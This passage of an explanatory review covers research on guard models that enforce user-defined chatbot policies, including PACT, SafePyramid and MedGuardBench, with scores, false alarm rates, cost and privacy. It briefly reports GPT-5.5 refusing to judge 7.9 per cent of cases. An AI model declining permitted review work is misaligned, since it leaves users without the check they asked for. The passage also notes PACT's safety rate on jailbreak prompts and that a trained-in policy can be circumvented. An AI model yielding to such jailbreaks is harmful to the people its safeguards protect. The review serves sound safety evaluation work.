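Si and colleagues call it a user policy, but they wrote the categories themselves and assigned the actions at random in their main test. They recommend using the system only where an institution can oversee it, because someone could misuse the "comply" setting.

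That test used 5,361 requests in five categories that PACT had not seen in training, such as gambling and political satire. The score combines how helpful a reply is with whether it fits the policy. PACT scored 0.557, and the next best model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.425.

PACT's whole lead came from content that the policy allowed, where it scored 0.885 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.541. Where the policy said to redirect the user, PACT scored 0.228, below gpt-oss-20b's 0.309. The measure rewards full answers, so neither model could score highly for redirecting. The test is therefore better evidence that PACT can loosen limits than that it can tighten them, though most people who want a guardrail want tighter limits.

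Training the model to name the risk before answering raised its score from 0.234 to 0.557. The extra step makes replies longer, though, and if the model puts a request in the wrong category, it takes the wrong action.

Si and colleagues describe the global policy as non-overridable, but the model learns to follow it through training and can fail to do so. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that includes attempts to get round safety training, 88 per cent of PACT's replies were safe.

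### How well guard models apply a new policy

A guard model for personal rules would have to apply a policy it had never seen. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The guard model had to list exactly which rules the chatbot had broken.

- Level 0 has about 16 rules that the model can judge independently.
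- Level 1 has about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions that change how other rules apply.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules written in invented terms. The policy defines these terms, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

The table shows how often several models got the whole list right. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open guard model from OpenAI that takes its policy from the prompt. In the "one rule at a time" rows, software gave the model each rule separately, with any related context, then combined the answers.

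| Model and method | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are low partly because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If GPT-5.5 judged each rule independently, it would need to judge about 96 per cent of rules correctly to get 54 per cent of the Level 0 lists right. At the same accuracy, it would get about 33 per cent of lists right with 29 rules, which is close to its actual Level 1 score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop at Level 1 to the exceptions and conditions, but for GPT-5.5 the larger number of rules could explain it. With 33 rules, the same calculation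 gives about 28 per cent, so the invented terms do seem to have made Level 2 harder.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard's collapse at Level 1 is much too large for this to explain. It did much better when given one rule at a time, so it evidently had trouble handling the whole policy at once. DynaGuard, another guard model made for user-defined policies, got only 6.5 per cent of the Level 0 lists right even when given one rule at a time.

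A person with two or three plain rules would be asking for much less than this. But a guard model could still make one of the mistakes that the researchers found at Level 0, reacting to a phrase without checking what the chatbot meant by it. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged claims that the chatbot had denied or had only attributed to someone else. A guard model could similarly flag "It's wrong to assume that surgeons are men" for assuming that surgeons are men.

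GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9 per cent of the cases when it received the whole policy, and the scores exclude those refusals. If a guard model refuses to assess an upsetting conversation, the user has no check on that conversation.

Other AI models wrote the conversations and the policies, and a majority vote among models decided the correct answers. Human experts agreed with over 90 per cent of the answers in a sample. The researchers did not measure how well people would do on the whole task. The scores date from June 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

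### Teaching a guard model to use personal facts

Whether a reply breaks a rule can depend on facts that aren't in the reply, as in the email about swapping shifts. Similarly, a dose of ibuprofen that is fine for most adults can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 invented prescriptions for 87 common medicines. Each comes with a patient profile of 20 entries, such as age, allergies, kidney function and current medicines. A guardrail has to decide whether the prescription is safe for that patient and identify the risks from a list of 17.

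Without extra training, language models barely used the profile, and removing it hardly changed their accuracy. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the chat history did not help GPT-4o on its own. So giving a guard model personal information isn't enough by itself.

The researchers then trained six models twice, once with the profiles and once without. The versions trained with profiles were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate on medicines that had not appeared in training. The main difference was in the false alarm rate, which was 12 to 40 points lower. The versions trained without profiles caught many dangerous prescriptions but also flagged many safe ones.

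The comparison probably overstates the benefit somewhat. The researchers trained both versions to reproduce explanations that mentioned the patient's details, which was impossible for the version that couldn't see them. They acknowledge that more suitable training could have narrowed the gap.

A further round of training taught the models to write down the evidence for each risk before deciding whether to flag it. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced false alarms from 16.0 to 9.7 per cent of safe prescriptions. The most accurate model, a version of Qwen3-14B, still missed 4 per cent of dangerous prescriptions and flagged 7 per cent of safe ones. On records of real patients, the trained models found most of the hazards, but only 27 to 41 per cent of the risk categories they flagged were correct. Khosravi and colleagues say nobody should use the models for patient care without a doctor's oversight.

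The limits in this case came from drug reference works rather than from patients, which makes sense because drug interactions don't depend on what a patient prefers. Training also worked well because the researchers had thousands of examples with a right answer, which a user who invents a rule about stories doesn't have.

### Who wrote the limits, and what they say about gender

None of these studies had people write a rule for their own chatbot and then checked whether the software enforced it.

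| System or test | Who wrote the limit | Test of gendered output |
|---|---|---|
| PSG-Agent | Software, from an inferred profile | None |
| PACT | The researchers | None |
| Coroi's method | Software, from past ratings | None, though it measured identity attacks |
| SafePyramid | AI models | Some conversations concern sex discrimination |
| MedGuardBench | The researchers, using drug references | None; gender is an entry in the profile |

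Several of the designs would also miss ordinary stereotypes. In the shift-swap email, PACT would classify only the request, which is harmless, so it would miss the guessed "he" in the reply. Coroi's classifier would miss it too, because it looks for toxicity and "he" isn't toxic. Such classifiers can also give high toxicity scores to harmless text that mentions a person's identity, so steering with them might make a chatbot less likely to mention gay or transgender people at all.

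PSG-Agent's Response Guard reads the reply, but it enforces system-generated criteria about harm to the user. A guard model like GPT-OSS-Safeguard fits the task best, because it accepts any written rule and could read the request and the reply together. SafePyramid has 30 scenarios about discrimination, including a pension calculator that treats the sexes differently and a gym that excludes transgender women. These scenarios concern advice about policies more than the pronouns in an email.

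The closest evidence on gendered output comes from the multilingual meeting summaries, where GPT-4o was poor at spotting mistakes about a person's known gender. This is a reason to test any guard model on gender before trusting it.

### Compared with a plain prompt

An outside check can greatly reduce the number of broken rules, even if it is far from perfect. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 2 per cent of its replies, and a guard model catches 90 per cent of those breaches so that the software can correct them. The chance that fifty replies in a row will follow the rule rises from 36 to 90 per cent.

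But suppose the guard model also flags 7 per cent of good replies, as the most accurate medical guardrail did with safe prescriptions. In fifty replies, it would raise nearly four false alarms for every real breach it caught. For a rule about pronouns, a false alarm might cause a needless rewrite. If the software blocked flagged replies instead of rewriting them, the user would probably switch it off. A check is also less useful if the guard model tends to miss the same problems as the chatbot, which is likely when both are the same model.

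A saved sentence takes almost no compute to process, but a guard model has to read the request, the reply and the policy. Checking 16 rules separately means reading the conversation 16 times, and PSG-Agent can call a language model several times for a single request. The most accurate model isn't always necessary, though. In the SafePyramid tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 came close to GPT-5.5 overall at a much lower cost.

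Checks also cause delays. Coroi's method cut the model's speed from about 31 tokens a second to about 14, so a reply of 400 tokens would take 29 seconds instead of 13. Chatbots usually show a reply as they write it, but if a guard model needs the whole reply, the user can't see any of it until it is finished.

The privacy risk of a check depends on how much information about the user it requires. "Don't guess anyone's gender" reveals very little about the user, and a guard model can enforce it without a profile. PSG-Agent searches old conversations for health problems, psychological conditions and personality traits, and can get them wrong. If another company runs the guard model, that company also receives the conversation. Running the model on the user's own computer avoids this.

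Few people could set up such a check today. OpenAI has released the weights of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and a skilled user with a powerful computer could connect the smaller version to a chatbot through a programming interface. Coroi's method needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, so it can't work inside the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude apps. PACT is itself a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, so anyone who wanted its controls would have to use it instead of a stronger model.

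Anyone can do a simple version of this check by hand. The user opens a new chat, ideally with a different company's chatbot, pastes in one rule, the original request and the reply, and asks for a quote of any words that break the rule before a verdict. The quotes let the user spot a false alarm quickly, and the request shows whether the first chatbot guessed the surgeon's gender or the user had mentioned it. This takes a minute or two, which is reasonable for a job reference but too much trouble for every message.
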